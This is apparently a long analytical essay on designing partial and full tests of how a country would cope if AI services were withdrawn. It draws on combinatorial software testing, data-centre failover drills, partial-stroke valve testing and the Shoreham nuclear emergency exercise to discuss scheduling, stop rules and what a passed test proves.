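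*Preliminary interdependency analysis* (Bloomfield, Popov and colleagues, 2017), a work on infrastructure, begins with a qualitative analysis of what depends on what. Organisers of a partial test could begin the same way, by asking staff to list the help they need. They would then have to check the lists, since staff may be wrong. A pharmacy could close for a day while its pharmacist tries to fill 50 mock prescriptions using only the help listed.

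### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

A map of dependencies still leaves too many combinations to test, since ten sectors that can each be running or shut down have 1,024. Interaction testing uses a small number of tests that together cover every combination of a few conditions. For example, Kuhn (2012) describes software that failed only when an altitude setting was zero and a flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing every pair of settings would have found this fault without testing every combination of all the settings.

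The method relies on evidence that few failures need many conditions at once. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system under development. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) reports that a single condition triggered 67% of the failures, one or two triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%.

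The 2004 paper compares these results with earlier studies of other software. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected the failures behind 97% of the 109 medical-device recalls that had enough detail to analyse, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions. One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures in a web browser and a web server, and no failure needed more than six. NIST (2016), the US standards institute where Kuhn works, still knew of no software failure that involved more than six conditions.

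If no failure needs more than four conditions to occur, testing every combination of four is nearly as good as testing everything, and it takes far fewer tests. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a device with 20 settings, each with ten possible values. Testing it completely would take 10²⁰ tests. There are 4,845 ways to choose four settings, and each choice has 10,000 combinations of values, which makes 48,450,000 four-way combinations. But every test sets all 20 values, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations at once. If no combination were repeated, 10,000 tests would cover them all, and in practice about 20,000 would be enough.

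Testing only pairs is cheaper still, but it can miss 10% to 40% of faults or more, according to the 2010 guide.

### Whether the software evidence applies to societies

Some failures of large organisations also need only two conditions. TSB's new banking platform had trouble when both data centres were active, and the restart of the Texas grid was at risk if gas and electricity failed together. Testing sectors in pairs would be a good way to look for similar problems after AI is lost.

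The evidence gives much weaker support for stopping at pairs, or even at groups of six. People report the failures that happen, and combinations of many unusual conditions rarely happen. Suppose ten conditions each hold 10% of the time, independently. Any two hold together 1% of the time, but all ten hold together only one ten-billionth of the time. Software could contain many faults that appear only when all ten hold, as they would in a total halt, and error reports would hardly ever include one.

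Kuhn and colleagues caution that the method may work less well when failures depend on the order of events, and that testers have to divide continuous quantities into a few ranges. Both problems would arise in a society without AI, as stocks run down and queues grow over several days. They suggest basing the size of the combinations on the failure history of similar systems, but no such history exists for AI withdrawals.

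The method would also miss the staff shortage in the ten-region example unless the tests covered groups of at least five regions.

### Ten sectors in five test days

Suppose the organisers want every pair among ten sectors to lose AI together at least once. Testing each pair separately would take 45 tests, but five one-day tests are enough if each sector loses AI on a different set of three days. There are ten ways to choose three days out of five, and any two of these sets share a day, because two sets with no day in common would need six days.

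| Sector | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | off | off | off | | |
| Telecoms | off | off | | off | |
| Transport | off | off | | | off |
| Health care | off | | off | off | |
| Food | off | | off | | off |
| Fuel | off | | | off | off |
| Power | | off | off | off | |
| Water | | off | off | | off |
| Emergency services | | off | | off | off |
| Public administration | | | off | off | off |

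Six sectors lose AI each day, for a total of 30 sector-days without AI, compared with 90 for the 45 separate tests. For every pair, the schedule also includes at least one day when only the first sector has AI and another when only the second does. Each "day" could last a week, with time between tests for the sectors to recover.

The schedule can also help organisers work out which pair of sectors caused a failure. Suppose clinics run out of medicines only on day 1. If a single pair is the cause and the failure recurs whenever both sectors lose AI, the pair must be one of the three that are off together only on that day: payments and fuel, telecoms and food, or transport and health care. Transport and health care seems the most likely cause, and the organisers could confirm it with one further test. The schedule narrows any such failure to three pairs. In a real society, a failure might not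 recur so reliably, so the organisers might need to repeat some days.

Larger groups are less well covered:

| Sectors in the group | Possible groups | Groups off together at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 120 | 90 |
| 4 | 210 | 75 |
| 5 | 252 | 30 |
| 6 | 210 | 5 |
| 7 or more | 176 | 0 |

Payments, fuel and power, for example, never lose AI on the same day. If the map of dependencies suggests that these three matter together, the organisers can swap their days with other sectors' or add a test. To cover every set of three sectors, they could use a standard table from interaction testing. Kuhn shows that 13 tests can cover all eight on-and-off combinations for every set of three factors out of ten. Such a table may include a test with everything off, which the organisers would have to leave out because it would be a total halt.

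Withdrawing AI from six sectors across a country would be a very severe test, so the organisers could run the schedule in one town or province instead. This would strain the links between local sectors, but links to national organisations, such as a bank's head office, would have to be handled separately.

### Sealing the region against outside help

A sealed test can block borrowed staff and any other outside help that would be missing in a total halt. In the ten-region example, it would reveal the staff shortage on the first day.

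A complete seal is too strict if some regions would have people to spare even in a total halt. For example, it would stop a region with 40 spare staff that needs only 20 from lending the other 20 to a neighbour. The organisers could instead give each region a share of the national pool in proportion to its need. Ten identical regions would get 40 people each, the same as under a complete seal. In the earlier variation where the capital had 37% of the national need, it would get 148 people instead of its own 40, and would still be 222 short. Sharing the pool this way may be closer to what a government would do. Scarce specialists, such as pharmacists, would need a separate allowance.

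Data centres depend on similar help. Meta keeps extra capacity so that healthy regions can take over the work of a failed one (@Scale, 2023). *Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues) describes the software that moves this work, which Facebook had used in more than 100 data-centre outages and tested regularly. This record is good evidence about losing one data centre, but not about losing all of them at once.

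In Google's earthquake test, some teams avoided the loss of a data centre by moving their work to the computers on their desks. A real earthquake near headquarters would probably have cut those off too, so the testers disconnected the whole campus and these workarounds failed. Krishnan says Google also deliberately keeps key experts and managers out of its tests. Organisers of an AI test could also exclude any specialist whom every region would want at once.

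People may still find a way around the seal. In another Google test, a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel for its generators without the usual approvers. The company had an emergency spending procedure, but the staff didn't know where to find it, so one employee offered to put the six-figure cost on his own credit card. Improvising like this is part of coping, but the organisers should ask whether it would still work if every region tried it on the same day, when the fuel company might not have enough diesel for them all.

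The seal also has to block substitute AI, including rival providers' models, older models, and models that run on people's own computers and phones. Some staff will probably still use AI during the test, so organisers should ask them to report any work they did with it, without penalty, and should count that work separately.

Work that an AI did before it was shut down can hide a dependence on it. A hospital, for example, might still be using a staff rota that its AI wrote for the whole month. Meta found a similar problem with stored copies of data, which let software run for a while after the original source had failed. Organisers can replace the AI-written rota on the first morning, or continue the test until the rota runs out.

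### Adding the demand from other regions

Organisers can imitate some of the extra demand a region would face in a total halt by having volunteers telephone clinics, send mock orders to wholesalers or queue at bank counters.

Suppose a health advice line can handle 60 calls an hour without AI and normally receives 40. During a regional test, ten of those callers use a neighbouring region's line instead, which leaves 30. In a total halt, the ten would return, and perhaps 15 more people would call each hour because other services had closed. During the test, the organisers can have volunteers make the missing 25 calls an hour. According to the simple queueing formula for one server, this would raise the average time a caller spends waiting and talking from two minutes to 12.

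Mock calls are also safer than real ones, since volunteers can hang up as soon as real callers have to wait too long. The volunteers should act as real callers would, including calling back when nobody answers. The number of extra calls is a guess, so the organisers should try a low and a high estimate.

Demand can also appear where nobody planned for it. When engineers in Google's earthquake test found they couldn't work, they all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafes. Observers should therefore watch services outside the test plan as well as those in it.

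Fixing one part of a fallback can overload the next. In Google's first test of its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the correct conference call. In the next test, more than 100 people found the plan, but the conference line could hold only 40 callers. Organisers should repeat a test after making repairs, because the first problem may have hidden another.

### Running down stocks and restarting

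A test also has to last long enough to use up the supplies that protect people at first. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 packs of a medicine, uses 100 a day and can get only 70 a day when it orders by hand. It would run out after about 33 days, but at the end of a three-day test it would still have 910 packs and appear to be coping well.

The organisers can shorten the wait by locking most of the stock in a cupboard. With 60 packs on the shelf, the clinic would run short after two days, and staff could open the cupboard if a patient needed the medicine. The same approach works for fuel, cash and spare parts. It doesn't work for tiredness, so at least a few teams would have to work without AI for several weeks.

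The test should also include restarting the AI. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes tests in which the company cuts power to an entire data-centre region without warning. A typical region is 50 to 60 times the size of the groups of machines that Meta usually expects to fail together. When the power returns, millions of services have to start at once and find one another, and Meta had long worried that circular dependencies would prevent this.

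The organisers of an AI shutdown test should keep recording until staff have cleared the backlog and entered their paper records into the computers. If the organisers restore AI to one sector at a time, the order may matter. For example, a warehouse that gets its AI back before the transport company does might send out more goods than the drivers can deliver. Two restarts, the second in the reverse order of the first, are enough to show every pair of sectors restarting in both orders.

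### Joining a live region to a simulated country

Even a sealed region is surrounded by a country that still has AI. The organisers can't make the other regions fail, but they can use a computer model to estimate what those regions would do and then impose the results on the live one:

1. Each evening, organisations in the live region report what they lacked, what arrived late and whom they asked for help.
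2. The model adds these reports to its estimates for the other regions in a total halt. It calculates how much help the live region would get and which deliveries would fail to arrive.
3. The next morning, the organisers refuse or grant requests for staff, hold some lorries at the depot and tell volunteers how many calls to make.
4. The live region responds, and its new reports go back into the model.

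In a test like this, outside help can change from day to day. For instance, if some simulated regions finished their urgent work in the second week, the model could release 20 of their staff to the live region.

Engineers with only a few computers use a related method to test software that will run on hundreds. *ScaleCheck* (Stuardo, Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues, 2019) collects 55 faults that users had reported from clusters of 100 to 1,900 machines, or nodes, and that engineers could reproduce only at a large scale. In one case, each node regularly sent the others a message about the state of the cluster. When a large cluster started up, the work of processing these messages grew with the cube of the number of nodes, so doubling the cluster meant eight times the work. Messages piled up, and nodes repeatedly marked healthy neighbours as dead.

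A cluster of 30 nodes was too small to show these failures. But by adding nodes one at a time, the researchers could see which lists in the software grew with the cluster, and so which calculations might become too slow. Organisers of AI shutdown tests could look for similar warnings by measuring how much staff, telephone time or fuel each additional town uses, even while every town is coping.

To see the failures themselves, the researchers ran the software of up to 512 nodes on a single 16-core computer. They first recorded the heaviest calculations' running times and results. During the test, the software waited for the recorded time and then used the recorded result, so hundreds of nodes weren't competing for the same processor. The method reproduced ten known faults and found four new ones.

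The timing was essential. The start-up fault produced about 2,000 false reports of dead nodes in a real cluster of 256 nodes. When the researchers ran 256 nodes on one computer without the recorded waits, they counted 21,000. A simulation of a country could similarly show a cascade that wouldn't happen in reality if its timings were wrong.

An AI shutdown test in one region could simulate a hospital in another region with a timed reply. If that hospital had taken 40 minutes to refuse a transfer during its own test without AI, the region being tested would wait 40 minutes and then get a refusal. This method is weaker than ScaleCheck, which runs the actual software, because nobody has a program that describes how a hospital behaves. The real hospital might take much longer to reply if ten others were calling it. The organisers could check the simulation by using it for one neighbouring region,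 then testing both regions live and comparing the results. If the results differed, the organisers would have little reason to trust the simulation for the rest of the country.

### Links that nobody listed

Designers can test only the links they have thought of, which is a serious objection to all this planning. Bondank and Chester, who study the effects of extreme weather, note that failures often cascade between infrastructures in unpredictable ways. Interaction testing has the same weakness. In DDJ's *Conversations*, a programming magazine interview, a researcher points out that testers have to identify the conditions before they can combine them.

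A test can reveal some unknown dependencies by cutting off everything except a short list of permitted help. Meta's engineers found that a routine upgrade of a programming language had made some recovery tools depend on obscure services. They would never have thought to block those services, but their BellJar tests blocked everything that wasn't on the list, so the tools failed and the engineers discovered the dependence. An office could do the same by giving staff computers that run only the programs the staff have listed. This would be much harder across a province, where organisers would mostly have to block the AI services they know about.

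The ten-sector schedule can also expose links that nobody has listed, because shutting off AI in payments and transport on the same day strains every dependence between them in the tested area. But the schedule can't expose a dependence on something that stays on throughout, such as an AI weather service abroad. People from outside the planning team could help by looking for whatever has stayed the same in every test.

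### Protecting people during the test

Sealing a region can harm people. For example, a patient may get worse treatment if a hospital can't call a specialist in the next region. The organisers can avoid much of this harm by keeping outside help available and recording each use of it as a failure of the fallback. If a nurse calls the specialist, the patient still gets the treatment, but the hospital fails that part of the test.

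Some services should keep their AI during a partial test. Google exempts services it already knows would fail a particular test, since an outage would harm users without teaching engineers anything. Krishnan says that such a service can "prefail" but can't "prepass". If a dialysis clinic knows it can't schedule patients safely without AI, the organisers could likewise exempt it and count it as a failure.

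Exemptions make the test easier for everyone who relies on the exempt service. To reduce this effect, an exempt clinic could use AI for its own patients but answer requests from other organisations only as fast as it could without AI. Where even a short delay could be dangerous, staff could treat real patients with AI while a second team handled mock cases without it.

A large test could also start the cascade it is meant to detect. Google's tests have caused accidental outages and lost the company revenue, even with hundreds of staff involved. Meta began its power-loss tests in regions that were not yet in use, then moved to copies of working regions, the smallest live regions and finally large ones. An AI shutdown test could similarly begin with one office, then expand to a town and then a province.

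A test in a small area can still be demanding. Shutting off AI in six of a town's sectors, while limiting outside help and having volunteers add to the queues, would probably reveal more about links between sectors than shutting it off only in a province's banks. But the test couldn't locate a threshold without crossing it, so organisers would have to accept not knowing where it is or risk crossing it.

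### When to stop

The organisers should decide before the test what harm they will tolerate. In its power-loss tests, Meta accepts brief errors and a limited number of equipment failures, but not lost data, permanent damage to its buildings or lasting effects outside the tested region. Google requires a plan for reversing every test, and a central team watches all the tests at once and can stop any of them.

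For an AI test, the organisers could remove the strain in steps, so that a small problem doesn't have to end the whole exercise:

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Real callers wait too long for an urgent service | Volunteers stop making mock calls |
| A clinic runs out of a medicine it needs | Staff open the locked stock |
| The region can't safely cover its essential work | Organisers allow help from outside |
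| Delays spread beyond the tested region | The sector where they began gets its AI back |
| Someone suffers serious harm, or failures keep growing | All sectors get their AI back |

Staff in hospitals and control rooms should be able to trigger these steps themselves, because they may see danger before the central team does.

A stop rule also has to allow for the time it takes to restore the AI. Suppose a hospital can safely have 500 people waiting for test results, the queue grows by 50 an hour, and the AI takes six hours to restore. The queue will grow by another 300 in that time, so the organisers have to end the test when it reaches 200. An overload might also sustain itself after the AI is restored, as in the AWS outage of October 2025. The organisers should be ready to limit new work until the queues clear, for example by postponing routine appointments.

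Limits that are too strict would stop tests when nothing was wrong. If a city averages 20 late ambulances a day and the number varies at random, it will have more than 30 on a little over 1% of ordinary days. A rule that stopped the test at 31 would therefore cause few false alarms, but 50 such rules for different services could together stop about half of all one-day tests. The organisers could wait for a second warning sign before acting on minor problems, but if there are deaths or serious injuries, they should stop the test before investigating.

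If testers stop a test early, they should record when and why, and count the test as failed or unfinished. Otherwise, they would have a reason to stop whenever a region was about to fail.

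## How much is a passed partial test worth, and when is a full live halt justified?

A passed partial test is strong evidence of readiness for a total halt only if an unready country would probably have failed it. A full live halt, which withdraws AI everywhere as a rehearsal, would be much harder for an unready country to pass, but it would also do more harm.

### What a pass adds

Suppose organisers think a country is as likely to be ready for a total halt as not. A ready country would pass their test 95% of the time and occasionally fail through bad luck. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the country is ready after a pass:

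P(ready | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × u)

Here u is the chance that an unready country would pass. The result depends heavily on it:

| Chance that an unready country passes (u) | Chance of readiness after a pass | Chance of readiness after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 40% | 70% | 8% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |

Passing the easiest test raises the chance of readiness by only one percentage point, while failing it lowers the chance by 17. An easy test can therefore be worth running even though a pass means little.

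Repeating an easy test helps less than it seems to, because an unready country may pass every time for the same reason. If the results were independent, ten passes at u = 90% would raise the chance of readiness to 63%. Suppose instead that half of unready countries have local faults, so they pass each test 40% of the time. The other half have too few shared fallback staff, which a single-region test can't detect, so they pass as often as a ready country. One pass then raises the chance of readiness to 58%. Ten raise it to about two-thirds, and further passes can't raise it above that. A sealed test could raise it further, because a country with too few staff would probably fail it.

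Nobody knows u for an AI withdrawal, but organisers could estimate part of it by planting faults. For example, they could ask the only clerk who knows a pharmacy's paper procedure to stay at home, then run the test with mock prescriptions and see whether it records a failure. If the test misses four out of ten planted faults, u is roughly 40% for countries with one fault of that kind. This wouldn't help with faults that nobody has thought of.

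### Valves that engineers close only part of the way

Oil and gas engineers have a formula for combining partial and full tests. An emergency shutdown valve may stay open for years, but it has to close if the pressure in a pipeline rises too far. Closing it completely for a test often stops production, and shutting down and restarting a plant carries some risk. In a partial stroke test, the valve closes perhaps 15% of the way and then reopens, so production can continue.

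Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give the average unavailability of a single valve, which is the fraction of the time that a hidden fault would stop it from working:

unavailability ≈ cλT₁/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

In this formula, λ is the number of hidden faults per year, c is the share of them that a partial test can find, T₁ is the time between partial tests, and T₂ is the time between full tests. Each interval is halved because a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

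Suppose a valve develops 0.02 hidden faults a year, and partial tests can find 60% of them:

| Partial tests | Full test every 5 years | Full test every 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Every three months | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Every month | 0.021 | 0.081 |

Quarterly partial tests cut the unavailability by more than half, but monthly ones hardly improve on that. Even constant partial testing couldn't bring it below 0.020 or 0.080, because the remaining faults stay hidden until a full test or a real emergency. (The formula slightly overstates the unavailability when tests are far apart. The exact figure for quarterly partial tests and a full test every 20 years is about 0.077.)

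### How much a partial test can find

The value of c depends on how valves fail. Rausand and Lundteigen give this example, based on industry records and expert judgement:

| Fault | Share of all hidden faults | Share that a partial test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
| Starts late | 16% | 100% |
| Moves too slowly | 24% | 70% |
| Starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% |
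| Leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

Overall, a partial test could reveal about 65% of the faults. They then reduce this figure to allow for unreliable test results, using a checklist from their 2008 paper. Its questions include whether engineers have defined what counts as a pass and whether they check the position sensors. The example scores 0.89, which lowers c to about 58%. A "no" appears to earn half marks, so even a test with ten bad answers would score 0.5, which seems generous.

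A partial test of a valve can't find leaks, because they appear only when the valve is fully closed. Similarly, if a shortage arises only when five or more regions lose AI, no number of smaller tests would produce it.

Even for valves, c is hard to estimate. In *The effect of partial stroke testing on the reliability of safety valves*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2007) calculated c from two sets of industry failure records. For one class of gate valve, it was 27% in the records from 1988 to 1992 and 96% in those from 1993 to 1996. They considered the later data better, and estimated about 62% for the valves at Kristin, a Norwegian oil and gas field. With quarterly partial tests and a full test every five years, the unavailability in the earlier example would be 0.037 if c were 27% and 0.004 if it were 96%.

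This uncertainty matters most when a company uses partial tests as a reason to run fewer full ones. In the example, full tests every five years, without partial tests, give an unavailability of 0.05. If the company adds quarterly partial tests and believes that c is 60%, it can wait 12 years between full tests and expect the same unavailability. If c is really 27%, the unavailability will be about 0.09. Rausand and Lundteigen also warn that faults that only a full test can find may become more common when full tests are rare.

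Full tests can miss faults too. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, distinguish a partial test, which planners deliberately limit, from an imperfect one, which misses faults because of the test conditions or how people carry it out. In an example from Process Industry Informer, a partial test found 60% of a valve's hidden faults. Adding a full closure raised this to 70%, and adding a second full closure, under operating conditions, raised it to 90%.

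A country has no equivalent of these failure records, so organisers can't yet put numbers into the formula for an AI withdrawal. But its structure still shows that once frequent partial tests are finding the local faults, changing the tests to find other kinds of fault is more useful than running them more often.

### The Shoreham dispute

In the 1980s, a dispute over the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, raised the question of how complete an emergency exercise has to be. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) wanted to run the plant at full power. State and county governments would not prepare an emergency plan because they had concluded that local conditions made effective planning impossible, according to GAO's *Unique Features of Shoreham Nuclear Plant Emergency Planning*. LILCO wrote its own plan and used employees and contractors as emergency workers.

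The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluated an exercise of this plan on February 13, 1986. Suffolk County had made it a crime to take part in a test that simulated county officials' roles if the county legislature disapproved of the test. A federal court struck down that law three days before the exercise (Environmental Law Reporter, *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk*, 1986). By then it was too late to include sirens and radio warnings.

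In NRC's *Decision* (1988), an appeal board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, ruled that the exercise had covered too little:

- Only one of 11 school districts took part. LILCO's workers completed one bus route, after a 40-minute delay in sending the bus.
- LILCO contacted only two or three nursing homes and similar facilities, and FEMA evaluated one ambulance and one smaller vehicle for patients.
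- Nobody tested the plans for contaminated food and water within about 50 miles of the plant.

LILCO argued that FEMA had designed the exercise, that it was as thorough as those at other plants, and that organisers could test the remaining parts over six years. The board accepted a staggered schedule for plants already operating, but not for a plant seeking its first full-power licence. The rules required an exercise of all the major observable parts of the plan within the two years before licensing. The board did not decide whether a plant could meet this requirement through several exercises within those two years, which would have been closer to a rolling test.

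The board's reasoning is consistent with the Bayes' theorem calculation. If nobody could challenge the scope of an exercise, the people who chose what to test could determine the result by testing only the plan's strong points, which would reveal no serious flaws, or only its weakest points, which would guarantee failure.

Even a complete exercise would have left out much, because the rules did not require the public to take part. Organisers could check whether buses reached a school, but not whether parents would already have blocked the roads in a real emergency. The board also excused LILCO for not practising sending a warning to the radio station, because it saw little value in doing so when the station wasn't going to broadcast anything. An AI shutdown test is similarly limited if a clinic phones a wholesaler with a mock order and nobody tries to deliver it.

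### What the limited exercise still found

The exercise revealed serious problems despite its limited scope. NRC's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988) describes two unscripted messages reporting that a gravel truck and a fuel truck were blocking the roads. The coordinator who received the messages did not tell superiors or colleagues, and gave incomplete details to the people who had to check the obstructions.

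The plan also relied on traffic guides to keep evacuees moving. In one area, the guides took 50 to 70 minutes to reach their posts after LILCO deployed them. Across the exercise, many posts stayed empty until well after the roads would have become congested. More than 1,000 emergency workers took part, but they were only one of three shifts.

LILCO argued that a problem shouldn't count as a fundamental flaw if training or new equipment could easily fix it. The licensing board rejected this because the public would be unprotected until someone fixed the problem. But the board distinguished widespread failures from isolated mistakes. Organisers of AI tests would need a similar distinction, and should define it before the test so that nobody can later dismiss an inconvenient failure as minor.

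LILCO held further drills, and in October 1986, more than seven months after the exercise, its own contractor still found long delays in getting information from the emergency centre to workers. So a retest was needed to find out whether the repairs had worked.

These results were good evidence that LILCO wasn't ready, though a pass would have been weak evidence that it was. The dispute can't show how well the plan would have worked after better training. By September 1988, LILCO had negotiated a sale of the plant to New York State, which intended to dismantle it, but the state legislature had not yet approved the deal.

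### Making an untried plan seem familiar

The sociologist Lee Clarke discusses Shoreham in *Mission Improbable* (1999), along with plans for huge oil spills and for protecting civilians in a nuclear war. He calls these plans "fantasy documents" because planners had little relevant experience to base them on. He argues that planners make such a plan seem credible by comparing the untried event to a familiar one, such as a nuclear war to a natural disaster or a huge oil spill to a small one.

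The Shoreham hearings included a comparison of this kind. LILCO's witness used local police records of accidents in ordinary traffic to estimate how many would happen during a five-hour evacuation. After adjusting for population, he predicted three to five. The NRC licensing board gave more weight to the uncertainty than to the prediction, partly because frightened people might drive fast and take unusual risks early in an evacuation. It still found no reason to think the exercise's two road obstructions were too few.

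A passed regional test could lend credibility to a national plan in the same way. An official might say that the province had coped for three days, so the country would too. Both events involve losing AI, but the province could get help that the country couldn't.

Some comparisons are still reasonable despite Clarke's argument, because nobody has experienced a total halt and any forecast has to start from something more familiar. A plan can also reassure the public and still work, so the argument doesn't show that a particular plan would fail. Organisers can make a comparison more useful by listing what was still running during the familiar event, then asking whether the country would have coped without it.

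### The case for and against a full live halt

A full live halt would test every link at once, including links nobody had listed. All regions would need the shared fallback staff on the same day, and connections would weaken across the whole country. Organisers would also see whether AI services could restart together. No partial test can reproduce all of this, which is the best argument for a full live halt.

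The main objection to a full live halt is that it could harm people. Patients could die from delayed treatment, and the halt could start a cascade of failures that continued after the AI returned. In a regional test, organisers can call for outside help if something goes wrong, but in a full halt every region might need that help. Announcing the date would give attackers time to prepare, while a surprise halt would leave hospitals and power companies less able to protect people.

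Some of the harm would be economic. In McEachran's article on kill switches, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says losing a single model could disrupt work overnight and cause economic harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security adds that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few advanced models, so they might suffer more than large ones. These are predictions by security company executives, not measurements from a halt.

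A full live halt might also miss important problems. Like a short partial test, a one-day halt would end before stocks ran low, and it would show only how the country coped in that day's conditions. Companies that knew the date could finish urgent work beforehand and postpone the rest.

The halt might not be complete. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out in McEachran's article that AI also runs on laptops and mobile devices, so someone would have to find it all before shutting it down. A government also can't switch off AI in other countries, whose companies would continue to supply goods and services. If organisers exempted hospitals or air traffic control for safety, the halt would be a very large partial test.

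The result would also become less reliable with time. Suppose a country develops an average of one hidden fault every two years as it finds new uses for AI, and partial tests can find 60% of them. The chance of at least one new fault that partial tests couldn't find would be 18% one year after a successful full halt and 63% after five years. These rates are invented, but a country that is adopting AI quickly probably can't rely on one full halt for long.

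### Brief halts everywhere or long halts in one place

Organisers could limit the harm by making a test short or by keeping it small. A one-day halt everywhere and a 30-day halt in one region would reveal different problems:

| Problem | One-day halt everywhere | 30-day halt in one region |
|---|---|---|
| Regions need the same staff at once | Yes, if the need arises that day | Only with limits on borrowing |
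| An unlisted link between regions fails | Yes, if it fails that day | Probably not |
| Local stocks run out | Probably not | Yes |
| Local staff tire and backlogs grow | No | Yes |
| National stocks run out | Probably not | Probably not |

The last problem appears only when a halt is both wide and long. Suppose a national warehouse holds 10,000 pallets of medical supplies, and each of ten regions reduces that stock by a net 100 pallets a day when the region has no AI. A one-day national halt would use 1,000 pallets, and a 30-day halt in one region would use 3,000. Both tests would end with plenty in stock, but a total halt would empty the warehouse after ten days. Organisers could predict this from either test if they recorded how fast the stock fell.

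Running both the wide test and the long test is better than repeating one of them. Suppose a third of unready countries have faults that appear only in a wide halt, a third have faults that appear only in a long halt, and a third have faults that appear only in a halt that is both wide and long. If each test always finds its own kind of fault and a ready country always passes, passing one test raises the chance that a country is ready from 50% to 60%. Passing the other test as well raises it to 75%, while passing the same test again leaves it at 60%.

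A long regional test seems a better place to start than a one-day national halt, because organisers can stop it or bring in help more easily. They can also block borrowing and add mock demand to imitate part of a wider halt. Making the national halt imitate a month-long one is much harder, because locking away stocks across a whole country would be dangerous.

### When the harm might be worth it

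A government would have to compare the harm of a full live halt with the losses it could prevent. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a real total halt before the test result goes out of date. There is also a 40% chance that the country has a serious fault which only a full live halt would reveal, and finding the fault would allow the government to prevent half of the resulting loss. The expected benefit is:

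0.05 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1% of the loss

The fault would therefore have to cause more than 100 times as much harm in a real halt as the rehearsal does. That is possible if the rehearsal lasts an hour and the real halt lasts a month. But if the rehearsal had a 1% chance of causing the same loss as the real halt, that risk alone would cancel the benefit.

The calculation also depends on what the government could learn in other ways. If a count of fallback staff shows that the country is 600 people short, the government doesn't need a full live halt to prove it. If a province has just failed a regional test, the government already has something to fix. A full live halt is most useful when the country has passed its partial tests and only a national test could answer an important remaining question, such as whether AI services can restart together across the country.

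Even then, a halt of an hour or two at a quiet time would be easier to justify than a whole day. The government would still need stop rules, and it shouldn't present a pass as evidence that hospitals could cope for a week.

The case is stronger if a real total halt is likely. If the chance were 50% instead of 5%, the expected benefit would be 10% of the loss, and the fault would have to cause only ten times as much harm as the rehearsal. But a government that expected a halt soon might not have time to repair what it found, in which case the benefit would be much smaller.
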